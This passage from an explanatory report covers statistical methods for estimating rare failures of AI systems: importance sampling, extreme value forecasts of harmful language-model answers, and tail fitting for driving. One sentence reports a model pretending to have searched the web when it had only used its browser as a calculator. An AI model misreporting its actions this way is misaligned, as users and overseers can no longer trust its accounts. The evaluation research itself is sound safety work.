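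A curated set can limit the possible rate of rare failures with far fewer tests than a random one. Suppose a model had no bad scenario among the 1,505 segments that Xu and colleagues reserve for testing. By the rule of three, at most 0.2% of such events would be bad, which is 0.00006% of all driving. A random test would need five million clean scenarios to reach the same limit. But this holds only if the segments are a random sample of all the rare events that matter, and the search could only find events that matched its criteria. The 0.03% figure also doesn't give the weight of each of the set's 11 categories.

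The set can't yet provide collision rates either. Calculating them requires the position of everything the car might hit, which is hard to record for something like a flock of birds. Xu and colleagues instead score a planned path by how close it is to paths that human experts have rated.

### Searching for failures with a learned predictor

In random testing, most rollouts cover scenarios that the model handles easily. Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from each starting condition, and ran more tests where that probability was high. A finished model fails too rarely to provide enough training data for this network, so the researchers used records from earlier in the model's training, when it failed more often.

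Tests chosen this way overstate the failure rate unless the tester corrects for the choice. The correction, called importance sampling, is exposure weighting applied to a test that the tester has skewed on purpose. If $p_X(x)$ is how common a start $x$ is in use and $q(x)$ how often the tester picks it, the estimated failure rate after $n$ rollouts is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_X(X_t)}{q(X_t)}\, c_t ,$$

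where $c_t$ is 1 if rollout $t$ fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as the tester sometimes picks every start from which the model can fail. Uesato and colleagues prove that it varies least when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p_X(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the true probability of failure. A start with a 64% failure rate should therefore get eight times as many rollouts as an equally common one with a 1% rate.

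For model B, this rule raises the share of rollouts on hard scenarios from 1% to 11%. Each crash on a hard scenario then counts as 0.09 of a crash, and each crash on an easy one as 1.11. Even with a perfect predictor, this only halves the number of rollouts needed for a given accuracy, because 40% of B's crashes are spread over the easy scenarios. The reduction is much larger for models that fail very rarely and only from a few starts.

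Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car driving alone on randomly generated race tracks and on a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing. The car fails if it hits a wall, and the humanoid fails if it falls. The search figures below are medians over five trained models.

| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Rollouts to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
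| Median saving | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Rollouts to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Rollouts to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving | 14-fold | 34-fold |

Here, estimating the failure rate means getting within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. The savings are smaller than for finding a failure because an estimate has to cover every weak spot, not just one.

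The method also helps compare models. When Uesato and colleagues ran random tests on 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 had no failures by the end, so they could not rank those 36. With the predictor, they identified a version that failed less than a third as often as the one they would have chosen from random tests.

The predictor works only if the finished model fails in similar ways to its earlier versions, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose it rated B's hard scenarios at 0.01% instead of 60.4%. Only 0.16% of rollouts would start from them, a sixth of the share in a random test. A test of 500 rollouts would have a 45% chance of including no hard scenarios, in which case it would put B's collision rate near 0.4%. The formula would still be correct on average, but only because the occasional crash in a hard scenario would be weighted more than sixfold.

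To limit this risk, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random result if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. For the humanoid, they also used a predictor that gives higher failure probabilities to starts unlike any in its training data. But neither precaution can reveal a failure that the simulator doesn't contain, such as hitting a pedestrian when the car is tested alone on a race track.

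Another approach, subset simulation, reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. If one rollout in ten comes within two metres of another car, one in ten of those comes within one metre, and so on, six such steps reach a one-in-a-million event. The tester needs a score for how close each rollout came to failure. Such a score is hard to define in advance for many systems, so *SCARCE* (2026) learns one from data.

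### Extrapolating from the worst results

The search methods still have to produce failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast failures that a test has not produced. Their equivalent of a per-trajectory collision rate is the probability $p$ that a language model's answer to a given query is harmful. They measure $p$ for each query they test and forecast the highest $p$ among many more queries than they tested.

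The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type for a transformed probability, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. The logarithm of the share of queries above $\psi$ is then close to a straight line at high values:

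$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad \psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a} .$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest values in the test. The second formula then gives the value that one query in $n$ exceeds.

To illustrate the extrapolation, suppose that in a hypothetical driving test, one scenario in 100 has a collision rate above 1%, and one in 1,000 has a rate above 5%. Between these two points, $-\ln p$ falls from 4.61 to 3.00, a factor of 0.65. If the line continues, each further tenfold drop in frequency multiplies it by 0.65 again. One scenario in 10,000 would then have a collision rate above 14%, and one in 100,000 would have a rate above 28%.

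Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, all meant to elicit harmful information from a model. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make each forecast and checked it on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. But some forecasts missed by far more, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the values of $\psi$.

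They also forecast how often a query's probability would exceed a given threshold when such queries were too rare to expect in the test. These forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, and the simpler method's were off by a factor of at least 2,000.

Applying this to driving would require many rollouts. Jones and colleagues could usually calculate a query's probability, however small, in a single pass through the language model. A driving tester has to estimate each collision rate from rollouts, so the ten highest measured rates would partly reflect bad luck. When Jones and colleagues had to estimate probabilities by repeated sampling, they needed 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) proposes extreme value theory for robots and cars too, but describes a general framework as an unsolved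 challenge.

### Power laws in driving behaviour

Driving researchers have also fitted tails to how vehicles move, which varies continuously and is recorded on every trip. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, together with a standard deviation. They divided each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation and found that the share of errors larger than $\sigma$ closely follows

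$$\delta(\sigma) = \left(1 + \frac{\sigma}{a}\right)^{1/k}, \qquad a > 0,\; k < 0 .$$

Sudden braking and acceleration are more common than a normal distribution predicts, because the share of errors beyond a given size falls much more slowly as that size increases. A power law fitted human and automated driving from the United States, Europe and China, with an average $R^2$ of about 0.97. Errors beyond five standard deviations were on average 71,000 times as common as a standard normal distribution predicts, but 0.88 times as common as the power law predicts.

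The 71,000-fold gap arises partly because the network predicts standard deviations that are too small. For Waymo's cars, the fitted curve has a standard deviation of about 2.1, not 1. A normal distribution that wide would put 1.6% of errors beyond five, compared with 3.1% for the fitted curve. The gap is large only further out, where the fitted curve puts more than 3,000 times as many errors beyond ten as the normal distribution does.

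Chen and colleagues then simulated traffic in which every vehicle's acceleration varied randomly, following either the normal distribution or the power law. With the normal distribution, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. With the power law, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with about 2 in reality, and simulated automated cars had 1.3, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 in reality. These results are encouraging because nobody adjusted the simulation to match real crash rates. But the statistical test reported for the human drivers implies that their rate of 3.1 is based on only about four crashes in 1.3 million miles, which is compatible with any rate from 0.8 to 8 per million.

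The power law could make simulated traffic more realistic, because the cars around the tested model would sometimes brake or accelerate as abruptly as real ones do. It does not describe how a model's collision rate varies between scenarios.

### New kinds of failure

Extrapolation assumes that the worst situations on the road follow the same pattern as the worst ones in the test. This assumption fails for model B. If a small test misses all of B's hard scenarios, any curve fitted to the rest would also forecast a collision rate of 0.4% for the worst scenario on the road, although the true rate is 60.4%.

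Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that this happens with real data. They applied Jones and colleagues' method to real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. They point out that a better forecasting method can't solve the problem if a model's results on common inputs contain little information about rare ones.

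*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports more reliable forecasts, made from 30% of a set of harmful queries and tested on the other 70%. But the set consists of 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each, so a random split puts some version of nearly every question in both parts. The forecasts were therefore rarely tested on a new kind of query.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model so that its worst results become predictable. In one experiment, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Layouts with many traps make up 0.15% of the total, so a test of 96 layouts usually has none, while a deployment of 1,920 includes about three. They repeatedly split the training layouts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and trained the agent to reduce the error in forecasting deployment results from test results. On new layouts, the squared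 forecast error fell 14-fold, and the agent's worst shortfall from the best possible score fell by more than two-thirds. Ordinary training for a higher score reduced the forecast error about as much but improved the worst case less. Both methods need the rare layouts in the training data, so neither can prepare a model for a danger that nobody has recorded.

Sampling from real use can reveal a failure that nobody thought to test for. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A search of the replies for unfamiliar misbehaviour would have revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. But Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would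 probably not appear in a sample of one million. Their worst forecast of a known misbehaviour was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulated setting differed from the real one, and a driving simulator can cause the same kind of error.

A physical model can help when there are no data on a failure. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) reports that physics-based weather models do better than learned ones on record-breaking events. Similarly, a tester can calculate a car's stopping distance on ice without any recorded crashes on ice, but only if the tester thinks to consider ice.

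If the scenarios are a random sample of real driving, the rule of three puts an upper limit on the total share of dangers, including those nobody has thought of, however many kinds there are. The Good–Turing estimate gives the share of driving made up of kinds of situation that the test missed. It divides the number of kinds that appeared exactly once by the number of scenarios. If 20 kinds appeared once each in 10,000 scenarios, the estimate is 0.2%.

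*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) warns that cars may face a very large number of hazards, each extremely rare. For example, 1,000 hazards that each occur in one situation in a million together affect 0.1% of situations. As with rare software faults, fixing these hazards one at a time may barely reduce the risk. The safety standard ISO 21448 requires developers to determine the remaining risk from rare cases, although *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that developers can't anticipate every such case.

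Another standard, UL 4600, therefore requires developers to keep measuring safety after release and to correct new hazards as they appear. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest tracking the highest probability of failure seen so far in use and updating their forecast as it rises. For cars, developers could track near misses instead, because they are more common than crashes and can reveal a new hazard before anyone is hurt.
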